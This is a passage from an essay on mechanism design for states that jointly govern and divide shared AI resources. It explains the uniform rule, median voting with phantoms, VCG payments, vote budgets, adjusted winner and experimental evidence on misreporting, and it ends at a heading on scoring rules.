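To find it, start with an equal split of 33.3 units each. A claims only 20, which leaves 80 for B and C, or 40 each. Both claim more than 40, so the final shares are 20, 40 and 40. Economists who study bankruptcy, where creditors claim more than a failed firm is worth, call this calculation constrained equal awards.

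C gains nothing by claiming 105 units, or 1,000, because the cap stays at 40. C can change the cap only by claiming less than 40, and it would then get less than 40. A already gets all it needs. Under proportional division, the states would reach the same shares if they inflated their claims up to a limit of 100. The uniform rule gives them these shares without the exaggeration, so the claims still show what each state needs.

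Sprumont proved that the uniform rule is the only division rule that is strategyproof, efficient and anonymous. Efficiency means that if the needs exceed the available amount, no state gets more than it needs. His proof shows that, under any efficient and strategyproof rule, the other states' claims set a minimum and a maximum for each state's share, and the state gets the amount in that range closest to its own claim.

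The example shows why this leaves only one possible division. If all three states claimed 100, equal treatment would give each of them 33.3, so a state whose partners both claim 100 has a ceiling of 33.3. Now suppose A claims 20. Its floor is zero, because its partners want the whole amount and an efficient rule could not force any of it on A. A therefore gets 20. B and C still claim 100 each, so they split the other 80 equally and each has a ceiling of 40. If B lowers its claim to 50, its ceiling stays at 40, because it depends only on the claims of A and C. B still gets 40, which leaves 40 for C. C's ceiling is therefore also 40, and C still gets 40 when it lowers its claim to 60.

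If the designer gives up any one of the three conditions, other rules become possible. Equal division is strategyproof and anonymous, but it gives A 13.3 units more than A wants. Proportional division is efficient and anonymous, but it rewards inflated claims. A queue, in which states take what they need in a fixed order, is efficient and strategyproof but not anonymous, because C gets 60 if it comes first and 30 if it comes last.

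The uniform rule can also divide a burden that the states must cover in full. If three states must together supply 100 inspectors and would like to send 10, 20 and 40, the rule sets a common minimum instead of a cap. A minimum of 30 brings the total to 100, so the states send 30, 30 and 40.

### Splitting claims and passing on shares

A claimant can gain by splitting into several claimants under the uniform rule, but not under proportional division. If C enters as three claimants needing 20 units each, each of the five claimants gets 20. C then receives its full 60, and B loses half its share.

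| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True need | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Proportional, all honest | 15.4 | 38.5 | 46.2 |
| Proportional, C claims 105 | 11.4 | 28.6 | 60 |
| Proportional, all inflate up to a limit of 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Uniform, all honest | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Uniform, C enters as three claimants | 20 | 20 | 60 |

Two states can also cheat together. Ju and colleagues point out that under constrained equal awards, creditors can gain by moving claims between them. If B passes 15 units of its claim to A, both claim 35 and each of the three states gets 33.3 units. Together, A and B get 66.7 units instead of 60. A can keep the 20 it needs and let B use the rest, perhaps in return for a favour.

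No rule that meets these basic conditions can resist both inflation and splitting, because a rule that is immune to splitting must be proportional. A designer who chooses the uniform rule therefore has to fix the list of claimants in advance and forbid them to transfer their shares. The list is fairly easy to fix, since everyone can see who is on it, but the ban is harder to enforce because A could secretly run B's programs on its own share.

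### When needs have no limit

Sprumont's theorem assumes single-peaked preferences, meaning that each state has one ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Running costs make this plausible in the example. If computing power were free and each state always wanted more, every honest claim would be 100. The rule would still be strategyproof, but it would give each state 33.3 units regardless of how it planned to use them.

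A party whose preferences have two peaks can gain by claiming less than it wants. Suppose C could use 60 units to train a new model or 20 to run an old one, and any amount in between would only add to its costs. If C honestly claims 60, it receives 40, which it likes less than 20, so it does better to claim 20. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (2025) proves that when preferences need not be single-peaked, no efficient and strategyproof rule can guarantee every party a share it likes at least as much as an equal one.

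States may also divide something whose parts differ, such as the hours of the day on a shared system. Each state then has a balance point, a time at which it values the hours before as much as the hours after. *Envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof division of a heterogeneous good between two agents* (2026) finds that, even for two parties, no rule has all three properties in its title if the parties' possible preferences include three or more different balance points.

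### A fixed extra vote on credences

The uniform rule gives each state its own share, whereas all the states have to live with the same division of seats in a moral parliament. In the earlier example, A wanted its values to have 60% of the seats, B wanted A's values to have 10%, and exaggerated reports brought the average to 50%.

Suppose the parliament instead takes the median of the two reports and a fixed extra vote at 50%. Honest reports of 60% and 10% give a median of 50%. A can't raise it, because any report above 50% leaves the extra vote in the middle, and a report below 50% could only lower the result. B can't lower it, for the same reason. As with the uniform rule, the outcome is the same as if both states had exaggerated, but the parliament now learns that both have doubts.

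In 1980 Hervé Moulin identified every rule of this kind. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) restates his theorem for a budget with two uses. A continuous rule that treats voters alike is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of the voters' reports and a set of fixed votes, called phantoms, with one more phantom than there are voters. Two states therefore need three phantoms. If these are at 0%, 50% and 100%, the outer two cancel out, and the result is the median of the two states' reports and 50%.

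The designer could move the middle phantom to 35%, which would reproduce the honest average in this example but favour B's values whenever the states disagreed strongly. Freeman and colleagues show that only evenly spaced phantoms divide the budget in proportion to support when each voter wants all of it spent on a single use. With three states, the phantoms are at 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so a value system that only one of the three supports gets a third of the seats.

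This rule encourages honest reports, but the median can differ from their average. With two states, the gap is at most 25 percentage points, as when reports of 100% and 50% give a median of 50% and an average of 75%. If both states just want as many seats as possible, they will claim certainty under this rule too, so their reports will give the parliament no information about their doubts.

### Several value systems

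With three or more value systems, taking a separate median for each can produce shares that don't add up to 100%. The table adapts an example from Freeman and colleagues, using value systems instead of budget items. The medians in the table add up to 110%.

| | Welfare | Liberty | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's report | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| B's report | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C's report | 90% | 0% | 10% |
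| Average | 46.7% | 33.3% | 20% |
| Separate medians | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Independent markets | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Freeman and colleagues solve this problem by moving the phantoms. All of them start at 0%, where every median is also 0%, and rise together until the medians add up to 100%. In the version called independent markets, the phantoms stay evenly spaced as they rise. In the example they stop at 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%. Welfare's share is then 40%, the median of these four numbers and the three reports of 0%, 50% and 90%.

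Freeman and colleagues prove that a state can't gain by lying to influence where the phantoms stop. Their proof splits the effect of a lie into two steps. In the first, the phantoms stay still, and the lie can only move the medians away from what the liar wants. In the second, the phantoms shift to bring the total back to 100%. This can help the liar, but never by more than the first step hurt it.

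The proof assumes that a state wants to minimize the sum of the gaps between each value system's actual and ideal shares, but governments may not think this way. Suppose A cares only about liberty and wants it to have 50%. If A reports 100% for liberty, the shares become 45%, 45% and 10%, so liberty gains 5 points. A has done worse by the assumed measure, because tradition is now much further from 50%, but a government devoted to one value system wouldn't mind.

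The result again matches what the states would reach through a contest. Freeman and colleagues describe a game in which each voter has one credit for each item and may spend any part of it, and the items receive shares in proportion to the credits spent on them. In equilibrium, A spends its full credits on liberty and tradition, B on welfare and liberty, and C on welfare alone. Liberty and welfare each receive two credits and tradition receives one, which gives the same shares of 40%, 40% and 20%.

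Independent markets is also vulnerable to splitting. Suppose two states, A and B, are each wholly committed to a different value system, and each system gets half the seats. If A persuades the parliament to list its value system as two variants and reports 50% for each, independent markets gives a third of the seats to each variant and a third to B's values. A's share rises from a half to two thirds, whereas averaging would have left it at a half. Ju and colleagues explain that averaging probabilities is a form of proportional division, so the total for a group of possibilities doesn't depend on how finely anyone divides it. States using independent markets would therefore need to agree on what counts as a separate value system before anyone reported a credence, and they could argue about that for a long time.

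Independent markets can also be inefficient. If one state reports 80%, 20% and 0% for three value systems, and another reports 80%, 0% and 20%, the rule gives the first value system only 60% and the others 20% each. Both states would prefer 80%, 10% and 10%. Among rules with moving phantoms, Freeman and colleagues found only one that is always efficient, and it tends to give everything to the majority. If 100 voters want the whole budget spent on one use and 99 want it spent on another, the 99 get nothing. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (de Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) later presented truthful rules that don't use moving phantoms, but proved that the known limits on fairness also apply to them if they are continuous and treat all voters alike and all uses alike.

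### Discarding part of what is shared

States that always want more can still do better than equal division if they are dividing several goods and want them in different proportions. Suppose A values all the capacity at 8 and all the data at 2, while B values them at 2 and 8. Equal division is worth 5 to each state. The Nash solution gives A the capacity and B the data, which is worth 8 to each. But A can gain by misreporting. If it claims to value capacity at 4 and data at 6, it gets all the capacity and a sixth of the data.

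Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, remove this temptation by throwing some of the goods away. Their partial allocation mechanism first computes the Nash solution from the reports. It then computes the solution again without each party in turn, to see how much that party's presence costs the others. If all parties have equal weight, each one keeps this fraction of its bundle:

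fraction kept = (product of the others' values when the party takes part) ÷ (product of the others' values when it is absent)

In the example, B gets 8 when A takes part and would get 10 if A were absent. A therefore keeps 80% of the capacity, which is worth 6.4 to it. B keeps 80% of the data, and the rest goes unused.

A can't gain by lying. Its final value is its true value for the bundle, multiplied by B's reported value and divided by a number that A's report can't affect. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two reported values, so it maximises A's final value when A reports truthfully. The argument requires that half a bundle is worth half as much as the whole.

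The waste is greatest when the states want the same thing. If there is only one good, the Nash solution gives each of two states half. B would get the whole good if A were absent, so A's presence halves what B gets, and A keeps only half of its own share. The same applies to B, so each state ends up with a quarter of the good and the mechanism discards the rest. Equal division would give each state twice as much and is also strategyproof. In the example with two goods, partial allocation beats equal division only if each state places more than about 71% of its total value on its preferred good.

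Cole and colleagues prove that every party gets at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the value it would get under the Nash solution, however many parties there are. With two parties of equal weight, the guarantee is one half, no better than equal division. With three, it is 44%, compared with a third under equal division. Other truthful mechanisms might do better, but none can guarantee two parties more than three quarters of their Nash values, and this limit falls towards one half as the number of parties grows.

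The mechanism can also give some parties more weight than others, but the designer has to set the weights. Cole and colleagues note that the parties can't be relied on to report them truthfully. States that wanted to base influence on credence would therefore need another way to find out what each state believed.

In practice, governments might not leave the discarded part unused. *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing* (2019) observes that it stays with the mechanism's designer, the government or the public. In a negotiation between governments, the states themselves might end up controlling it. Suppose A and B expect to divide the leftovers equally. If both report honestly, each gets a total value of 7.4. If A instead claims to value capacity and data at 5 each, B's presence appears to halve what A could have had, so B keeps only half the data. This leaves more data to divide afterwards. A's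 total rises to 7.7 and B's falls to 6.2.

The mechanism therefore gives states an incentive to report truthfully only if they believe they will never get whatever it leaves unallocated. Two governments that both wanted more computing power would have strong reason to reopen the talks once they saw idle chips. They could give the spare capacity to outsiders instead, but each government would then care which outsiders received it.

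### Budgets for shared projects

States jointly fund many projects that several of them can use. *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2023) considers a simple version of this problem, in which each voter either approves of a project or doesn't, and measures its satisfaction by the share of the budget that goes to projects it approves. With at least six voters and four projects, no rule is efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing a positive share, meaning that every voter sees at least some money go to a project it approves.

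A shorter proof needs only five voters if the rule must also treat all voters alike and all projects alike. Suppose five states are dividing a budget among four uses of a shared AI.

| State | Approves |
|---|---|
| A | Health |
| B | Health and education |
| C | Health and security |
| D | Energy and education |
| E, if honest | Health and energy |
| E, if lying | Energy and security |

If E is honest, swapping energy and education would only make B and E trade places, so energy and education must get equal shares. D needs a positive share, so both must get something. Since E doesn't approve of education, its satisfaction is below 100%.

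If E lies, education and security are in the same position and must get equal shares. If those shares were above zero, moving education's money to health and security's money to energy would help A and, according to the ballots, hurt nobody. An efficient rule must therefore spend the whole budget on health and energy. These are the two uses that E really approves, so the lie has raised its satisfaction to 100%.

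The general theorem doesn't require equal treatment. Brandl and colleagues used a program that solves large logical puzzles to find its proof, which uses 386 sets of ballots.

Known rules each achieve two of the three aims. The utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to the most widely approved project. It is efficient and strategyproof, but in the example health would get everything and D nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule divides the budget equally among the states and spends each state's part on whichever of its approved projects has the most support. It is strategyproof and gives everyone a positive share, but it can be inefficient. The Nash rule, which applies the Nash solution to the states' satisfaction, is efficient and fair, but a state can gain by lying.

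In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) measure how much a voter can gain by lying under rules of this kind. Under the Nash rule, a lie can at most double a voter's satisfaction. In the example, honest ballots give health 74% and energy and education 13% each. E's satisfaction is then 87%, and its lie raises this to 100%. Under three other rules, the largest possible gain grows in proportion to the number of voters or projects. Aziz and colleagues also prove that no rule satisfying average fair share can improve on the factor of two. The Nash rule satisfies this fairness condition, which requires any group of voters who approve a common project to have an average satisfaction at least equal to the group's share of the electorate.

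In their simulations, somebody could profit from lying under the Nash rule in almost every set of ballots, but the gains were never large. They suggest that gains this small may not tempt voters to lie, because it takes effort to learn the other voters' preferences and work out a useful lie. Small gains seem less likely to deter governments, which already study each other's positions. The bound also limits only the liar's gain, not other parties' losses. When E lies in the example, the shares become 60% for health and 40% for energy, and B's satisfaction falls from 87% to 60%.

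*Fair mixing*, a paper from 2017, shows that the conflict disappears if voters can benefit only from projects they approved on their ballots, which requires a designer who can exclude states from projects. The egalitarian rule, which first makes the least satisfied voter as well off as possible, is then efficient and guarantees each voter a fair share, and nobody gains by lying. In the example, an honest E gets 75% under this rule. If E falsely said that it didn't approve of health, it could raise its satisfaction to 100%, but only if it could still use the health services. If the other states exclude E from those services, it can use only energy, which gets 50%.

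Access to a shared AI is fairly easy to restrict, so exclusion could work for services such as medical advice or forecasting. It wouldn't work for research that makes AI safer, because a state that claimed not to want the research would still benefit from the lower risk.

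## Payments and fixed vote budgets as a price on exaggeration

A rule that can't exclude a state from a shared benefit can still charge it for the effect of its report on the others. The theorems on voting also don't apply when outcomes include payments, because their proofs assume that a party might rank the outcomes in any order, and every state would rather pay less. This restriction on preferences is enough to allow a strategyproof rule that chooses compromises.

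### Paying for the effect on others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment takes its name from William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed versions of it in the 1960s and 1970s. The rule adopts the option with the highest total reported value, and each state pays for the loss its report causes the others:

payment = (highest total the others could have had without the state) − (the others' total under the adopted option)

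Suppose the values in the three-state example are sums of money, in billions of dollars. Honest reports make Middle the winner, with these payments.

| | Others' best total without the state | Others' total under Middle | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 (Middle) | 16 | 0 |
| B | 17 (Permissive) | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 (Middle) | 12 | 0 |

Only B changes the result. Without B, A and C would adopt Permissive, which is worth 1 more to them than Middle, so B pays 1.

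Without payments, A could gain 4 by reporting 16 for Permissive instead of 10. The same report now costs A 9, because Permissive is worth only 7 to B and C together, while Middle is worth 16 to them. A ends up 5 worse off than if it had been honest. Reporting 1,600 would also cost 9, since the payment depends only on the harm to B and C.

Honesty is always a state's best strategy. After paying, a state is left with its true value for the adopted option, plus the value the others report for that option, minus a sum that its own report can't affect. The rule picks the option with the highest total reported value, so a state that reports its true values makes the rule maximise what that state has left. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) explain in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that each party in effect receives the group's entire gain, apart from a constant.

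The payment also deters states from exaggerating their credences. A state that overstates the probability of fast AI progress raises its reported value for a strict rule, just as it would by overstating the harm, and doing so can cost it just as much.

This works only if each state's values depend on its own information alone. If A has private evidence that fast progress is likely, seeing it would make B value a strict rule more highly. Ausubel and colleagues note that in such cases no payment scheme can make honesty best whatever the others report. Economists have designed payment schemes in which honesty is best as long as the others are honest.

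### Where the money goes and who can afford to pay

B's payment has to leave the group, because if the other two states split whatever each state pays, A could profit by exaggerating. A could report 14 for Permissive instead of 10. Middle would still win, by 22 to 21, but B would owe 5 instead of 1 and C would owe 2 instead of nothing, so A would collect 3.5 instead of 0.5. The states could give the money to an outsider, but they would be tempted to get it back, as with the discarded computing capacity in the previous section.

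Two states can also cheat together. If A and C each report 100 for Permissive, it wins and neither pays anything, because either report alone would have been enough. A gains 4 and C loses 3, so if A privately pays C 3.5, both are better off, while B loses 5. A negotiation between blocs of allied governments would offer many opportunities for such deals.

Payments also give richer states more influence. Suppose A is a rich country that would pay three times as much for the same benefits, so its honest values are 30, 18 and 0. Permissive then beats Middle by 37 to 34 in total value, and A pays 9 for an outcome worth 12 more to it than Middle. Under the rule, this is a gain for the group, although A's people may care no more about the result than B's do. A poor state that believes its survival is at stake can't report a value higher than it can pay.

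Payments are also hard to enforce against a sovereign state. B would owe a billion dollars for a compromise that it ranks second, and its legislature might well refuse to pay. The states could require deposits before the vote, but a government that expected to lose its deposit could decline to take part.

### What voluntary trade loses

The right to stay away reduces the gains from bargaining even when only two states are involved. Suppose one state has spare computing capacity and another may want to buy it. Each knows only its own value for the capacity, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. If the capacity changed hands whenever the buyer valued it more, the average gain would be 1/6.

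A VCG-style scheme achieves this. When the buyer reports the higher value, the buyer pays the seller's reported value and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither can gain by lying, because a state's report affects only whether the sale happens, and an honest report makes it happen exactly when the state would profit. But somebody else has to pay the difference between the two values, which also averages 1/6. The states can't cover it with an entry fee, because a buyer who values the capacity at 0 or a seller who values it at 1 gains nothing from the scheme and would refuse to pay.

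Ausubel and colleagues use this shortfall to prove the theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite published in 1983. Any other scheme that is efficient and makes honesty best on average must give each party the same expected gain as a VCG-style scheme, up to a fixed sum, so it runs into the same deficit. If trade may or may not be worthwhile, then, no scheme can meet all four of these conditions:

- Honesty is best on average.
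- Neither side expects to do worse than by walking away.
- The scheme needs no outside money.
- Trade happens whenever the buyer values the good more.

The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a continuous range, and that both sides are risk-neutral. If everyone knows that the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, a fixed price between the two ranges solves the problem.

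In the example, the best voluntary, self-financing scheme allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The states can reach this result by making sealed offers and splitting the difference, if they shade their offers so that a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the capacity is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so no sale takes place even though the buyer values the capacity more.

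More competition would reduce exaggeration. In a market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, exaggeration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m*, and the gains from trade lost to it shrink in proportion to 1/*m*². A market for ordinary computing time might have enough traders for this, but few states could sell access to a leading AI system.

Shared ownership can also reduce the incentive to exaggerate. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer on partners who own an asset and want to give all of it to whoever values it most. With two partners and the same range of values, an honest and efficient buyout is possible as long as neither owns more than about 79%. A sole owner always wants to exaggerate the asset's value, but a half-owner doesn't know whether it will end up buying or selling, and exaggerating could make it buy at too high a price. States that expect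 one of them to take over a joint AI project later would therefore do well to start with fairly equal shares.

The losses are much worse when the seller knows something about the buyer's value. Suppose access to an AI model is always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to the seller, but only the seller knows how good the model is. At a price of 0.8, the seller agrees only if its own value is below 0.8. Its value then averages 0.4, which makes the model worth 0.6 to the buyer on average, less than the price. The buyer would lose on average at every other price too. Ausubel and colleagues show that more elaborate schemes also fail, so a sale that would always benefit both states never takes place.

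### Balancing the budget in advance

The expected-externality mechanism keeps the money within the group. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, proposed it in 1979. VCG charges a state for the effect of its report on the others, given what they actually reported. The expected-externality mechanism instead charges for the average effect, given shared beliefs about the others' likely values. That average depends only on the state's own report, so the others can receive the payment without having a reason to change their reports.

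In one version for the sale of capacity, the buyer gets the capacity whenever *b* is greater than *s*, and it pays the seller 1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2 whether or not a sale takes place. If this amount is negative, the seller pays the buyer. A buyer whose true value is *b* but who reports *r* gets the capacity with probability *r*. Its expected gain is *br* − *r*²/2 minus a constant, and this gain is largest when *r* equals *b*. The seller has a matching reason to report honestly.

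Every worthwhile sale now goes through, and no outside money is needed. Each state expects to gain 1/12 before it learns its own value. But a buyer that knows the capacity is worth nothing to it expects to lose 1/12. Any buyer with a value below about 0.41, and any seller with a value above about 0.59, would rather stay out.

States would therefore have to commit before they knew their stakes. Governments negotiating over AI already have some idea of their stakes, and those that expected to pay would prefer a different rule. Hoffmann and Renes, who ran experiments on how people choose between decision rules, observe that people who dislike a public project often have a better chance of blocking it under an inefficient rule. A state that benefits from deadlock may oppose an efficient mechanism for the same reason. The mechanism also requires everyone to agree on how likely each value is, because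 its payments are averages weighted by those likelihoods.

### Rationing strong claims

If states won't pay money, a rule can give each state a fixed budget of votes to divide among decisions. A state that uses more votes to press a strong claim on one decision then has fewer left for the others.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, give an example in which two parties face a series of yes-or-no decisions. On each decision, a party wants either yes or no and values getting its way at either 1 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely. If each decision is settled on its own, a decision rule can't favour the party that cares more when the two disagree, because each would claim a stake of 2, so the best it can do is toss a coin.

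Now suppose there are many such decisions, and each party must report each of the four possibilities exactly a quarter of the time. A party that claims a 2 where its true stake is 1 must then report a 1 on another decision where its true stake is 2. It would be giving up some chance of winning the decision it cares more about for a better chance on the one it cares less about, so it does best to be as truthful as its quota allows. When the parties disagree, their combined value averages 1.75, compared with 1.5 under a coin toss.

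Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that this works for any decision problem that repeats often enough, if the stakes are independent across decisions and the target rule is Pareto-efficient on average. The method even gets around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. If two states must trade many separate blocks of capacity, each can report a given value only as often as it is expected to occur, and the share of blocks that go to the state that values them more approaches 100% as the number of blocks grows. To make parties willing to participate, the mechanism lets any of them reject the whole package after seeing the results, but not individual decisions.

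The mechanism also resists collusion by blocs better than VCG does. With three or more parties, it checks whether a group's reports vary suspiciously with another party's reports, and it replaces suspicious reports with random ones. As the number of decisions grows, the gain from collusion disappears.

Quotas sometimes force an honest party to lie, because its true stakes don't exactly match the expected frequencies. Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate that the share of forced lies falls roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of decisions. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened a bound in the original paper but confirmed that the share of lies still falls to zero as *K* grows. For bargaining problems, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version of the quota system whose losses shrink exponentially.

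### Saving votes and buying them at rising prices

Storable votes are a simpler budget. Each party gets a fixed number of votes for a series of decisions and can save them for the ones it cares about most. Suppose states A and B disagree on two motions. Winning the first is worth 2 to A and 8 to B, and winning the second is worth 8 to A and 2 to B. If each state has one vote per motion, both motions tie, and settling them by coin toss gives each state an expected 5. If each state can split its two votes freely, B can use both on the first motion and A both on the second, and each gets 8. Casella and colleagues (2006) list other voting methods that let strength of preference count, including lawyers' right to reject a limited number of jurors during jury selection.

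With a fixed vote budget, states don't need to agree on how often strong stakes should occur, but votes still aren't an accurate measure of stakes. A state that expects no opposition on a vital motion will spend few votes on it. The budget may also achieve nothing if the states care most about the same motion. In the earlier vote-trading example, both states cared more about computing power than about inspections. If each had two votes, each would put both on computing power, and coin tosses would decide both motions.

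Quadratic voting discourages states from spending everything they have on one decision. A party that wants *x* votes pays *x*², so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, whereas at a flat price a party that thought one vote worth buying would buy as many as it could. A party with stake *v* that thinks each vote has a small chance *p* of deciding the result does best to buy about *pv*/2 votes. If *p* is the same for every party, each buys votes in proportion to its stake.

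*One Man, One Bid* (2016) analyses a version with money in which each voter receives the average of the others' payments, so the money stays in the group. Unlike a VCG refund, this doesn't encourage voters to exaggerate, because a bid can't change what the others pay. Everyone does better than under majority voting, but the result becomes fully efficient only as the number of voters grows very large. With three states, a single vote may be very likely to decide the result, and that likelihood may differ between states, so the number of votes each state buys needn't be proportional to its stakes.

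Replacing money with a fixed budget of credits would stop states from using their wealth to buy influence. With 100 credits, a state could cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four issues. But it would have to judge what its credits might be worth later, and it would again have a reason to spend less on issues where it expected to win easily.

### Dividing 100 points

Steven Brams and Alan Taylor designed the adjusted winner procedure for two parties that have to settle several issues or divide several goods at once. New York University patented it and describes it in *Adjusted Winner*, an online guide. Each party distributes 100 points among the items, and each item first goes to the party that gave it more points. The party with the higher total then passes items, or part of one, to the other until their totals are equal, starting with the item on which their valuations are proportionally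 closest. If both parties are honest, the result is Pareto-efficient, and neither would rather have the other's share.

NYU illustrates manipulation with a divorcing couple and two paintings. The same numbers can describe two states, A and B, dividing computing capacity and data. A's true values are 75 points for capacity and 25 for data, while B's are 25 for capacity and 75 for data. If both report their values honestly, A gets the capacity, B gets the data, and each has 75 points.

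A state can gain by understating how much it wants an item it will win anyway. Suppose A knows B's points and reports 26 for capacity and 74 for data. A still gets the capacity, because 26 is more than B's 25, but it now appears to have only 26 points to B's 75. The procedure therefore gives A about a third of the data as well, which raises A's true total to about 83 and lowers B's to about 50.

B can play the same trick by reporting 74 for capacity and 26 for data. The table gives the true totals.

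| | B is honest | B misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 75, B 75 | A 50, B 83 |
| A misreports | A 83, B 50 | A 25, B 25 |

If both misreport, each wins the item it wants less. Under the Nash solution, matching lies could leave both states where honesty would have left them, but here each state loses two thirds of its value. An honest state is safer, since it gets at least half of its total value whatever its partner reports.

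*The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) shows that sometimes, whatever the two parties report, at least one could gain by changing its report, because each wants to place its points slightly above or below the other's. There is still a near-equilibrium in which one party is honest and the other copies it almost exactly, as when only B misreports in the table. With a suitable rule for breaking ties, exact equilibria exist, and in them the parties together get at least three quarters of the value they would get if both were honest.

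Supporters of adjusted winner point out that the Camp David agreement between Israel and Egypt was very close to what the procedure would have produced. But researchers assigned the points in that comparison, so it doesn't show what the two governments would have reported.

### Too few decisions about AI

Quotas depend on repeated decisions, and states may not make enough of them. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, there are four equally likely possibilities for the stakes of each decision. A party facing only four decisions has a 9% chance that its true stakes fit the quota, and on average it must misstate its stakes on about a third of the decisions. With 100 decisions, that average falls to about 7%. States running a shared AI might make hundreds of routine decisions about access and computing time, so a quota could suit those. A quota would work less well for decisions they may make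 only once, such as whether to allow a new kind of system or who should control it.

Quotas also require knowing how often a state's stakes should be high. Nobody has a record of this for unprecedented decisions, so the states would have to negotiate the figure. A government that convincingly exaggerated the intensity of its interests in that initial negotiation would get a larger quota of strong claims, which would benefit it in every later decision.

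Equal budgets avoid that argument, but they show only how much a decision matters to a state relative to its other decisions. A state for which every decision is vital gets the same budget as one for which none is. This limitation is reasonable for routine business, where stakes probably even out, but harder to accept for a state that faces a single threat to its survival.

The decisions may not be independent either. If a state believes the next vote could settle the balance of power for good, it has no reason to save anything for later votes. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that their result survives when decisions come one after another, but only if the parties are patient enough to care about the later ones. A state that has already used its strong claims also can't make another if an emergency arises. The other states could allow an exception, but every government would then have a reason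 to declare an emergency.

### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that people exaggerate readily and that a budget limits the damage. In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2012) had subjects play a simple voting game in which each subject alone knew how much they cared about the outcome. Subjects who were matched at random overwhelmingly exaggerated, which was their best strategy whatever their partners did. According to a 2006 draft, *Overcoming Incentive Constraints*, Jackson and Sonnenschein's quotas captured nearly all of the achievable gains.

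In *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict*, Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009) gave two parties with opposed preferences a fixed number of votes to spread across several issues. The 2010 version reports that subjects played honestly less often as they gained experience, and moved towards the strategies that theory predicts. They still came close to the total value predicted by theory. Governments would probably learn to game such a budget too, but it could still be worth having.

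Adjusted winner also worked fairly well in experiments where pairs of subjects used it to divide two goods. Subjects who knew that their partner had opposite preferences misrepresented their own dramatically, yet the outcomes were close to fully efficient, and almost nobody would have preferred the other's share. The mutual disaster in the table above was evidently rare. When subjects knew that both wanted the same good, only about a third of the outcomes were free of envy. When they didn't know their partner's preferences, they still bid strategically, but twice as many outcomes were free of envy.

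People also shade their reports when honesty would serve them best, which is more worrying for payment schemes. Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, tested a sale much like the VCG-style one above. Forty students, half of them buyers and half sellers, made sealed offers over 50 rounds with changing partners. Sellers' values ranged up to 100 and buyers' up to 200. If the buyer's offer was at least as high as the seller's, the buyer paid the seller's offer, the seller received the buyer's offer, and the experimenters paid the difference. The instructions stated plainly that a subject's own offer could affect only whether a deal took place.

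The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment without the subsidy. Shading of five units or less falls outside both columns.

| | Honest offers | Offers shaded by more than five units |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers, no subsidy | 9.7% | 67.9% |
| Buyers, subsidy | 30.9% | 44.9% |
| Sellers, no subsidy | 2.5% | 81.2% |
| Sellers, subsidy | 22.2% | 40.5% |

The buyers' figures somewhat overstate the mistake, because a buyer with a value above 100 could safely offer as little as 100. Sellers had no such leeway. With the subsidy, the subjects completed about 89% of the worthwhile deals, while honesty would have secured them all. An earlier version with the same incentives but a more complicated explanation of the earnings produced only about 80%.

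The subsidy was also open to collusion. If a buyer always offered 200 and a seller always asked for almost nothing, they would trade every time at the experimenters' expense. Two buyers and three sellers seemed to try something like this, although, unlike governments, they had no way to talk to their partners.

Subjects in laboratory auctions show the same reluctance to be honest. In Vickrey's sealed auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is always best. Yet subjects have bid honestly as little as 27% of the time.

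A finance ministry would understand a payment formula better than most students do, so it should make fewer mistakes. But Parco and Murphy's subjects became more honest over dozens of rounds in which they saw what their offers earned them. States deciding how to govern a powerful AI would get few such rounds, and their negotiators would have long experience of ordinary bargaining, where shading an offer usually gets a better deal.

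## Testing stated credences against events

Under payments and vote budgets, a state that exaggerates gives up money or votes, but its partners don't learn whether it has exaggerated. For claims about facts, they may find out later from events. If a government says that fast AI progress is 90% likely, its partners can wait to see whether it happens. A single outcome proves little, since an honest forecaster who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten, but partners can set the reward for each outcome so that an honest report earns the most on average. Credences in values need a different kind of test, since no event will settle them.

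### Proper scoring rules

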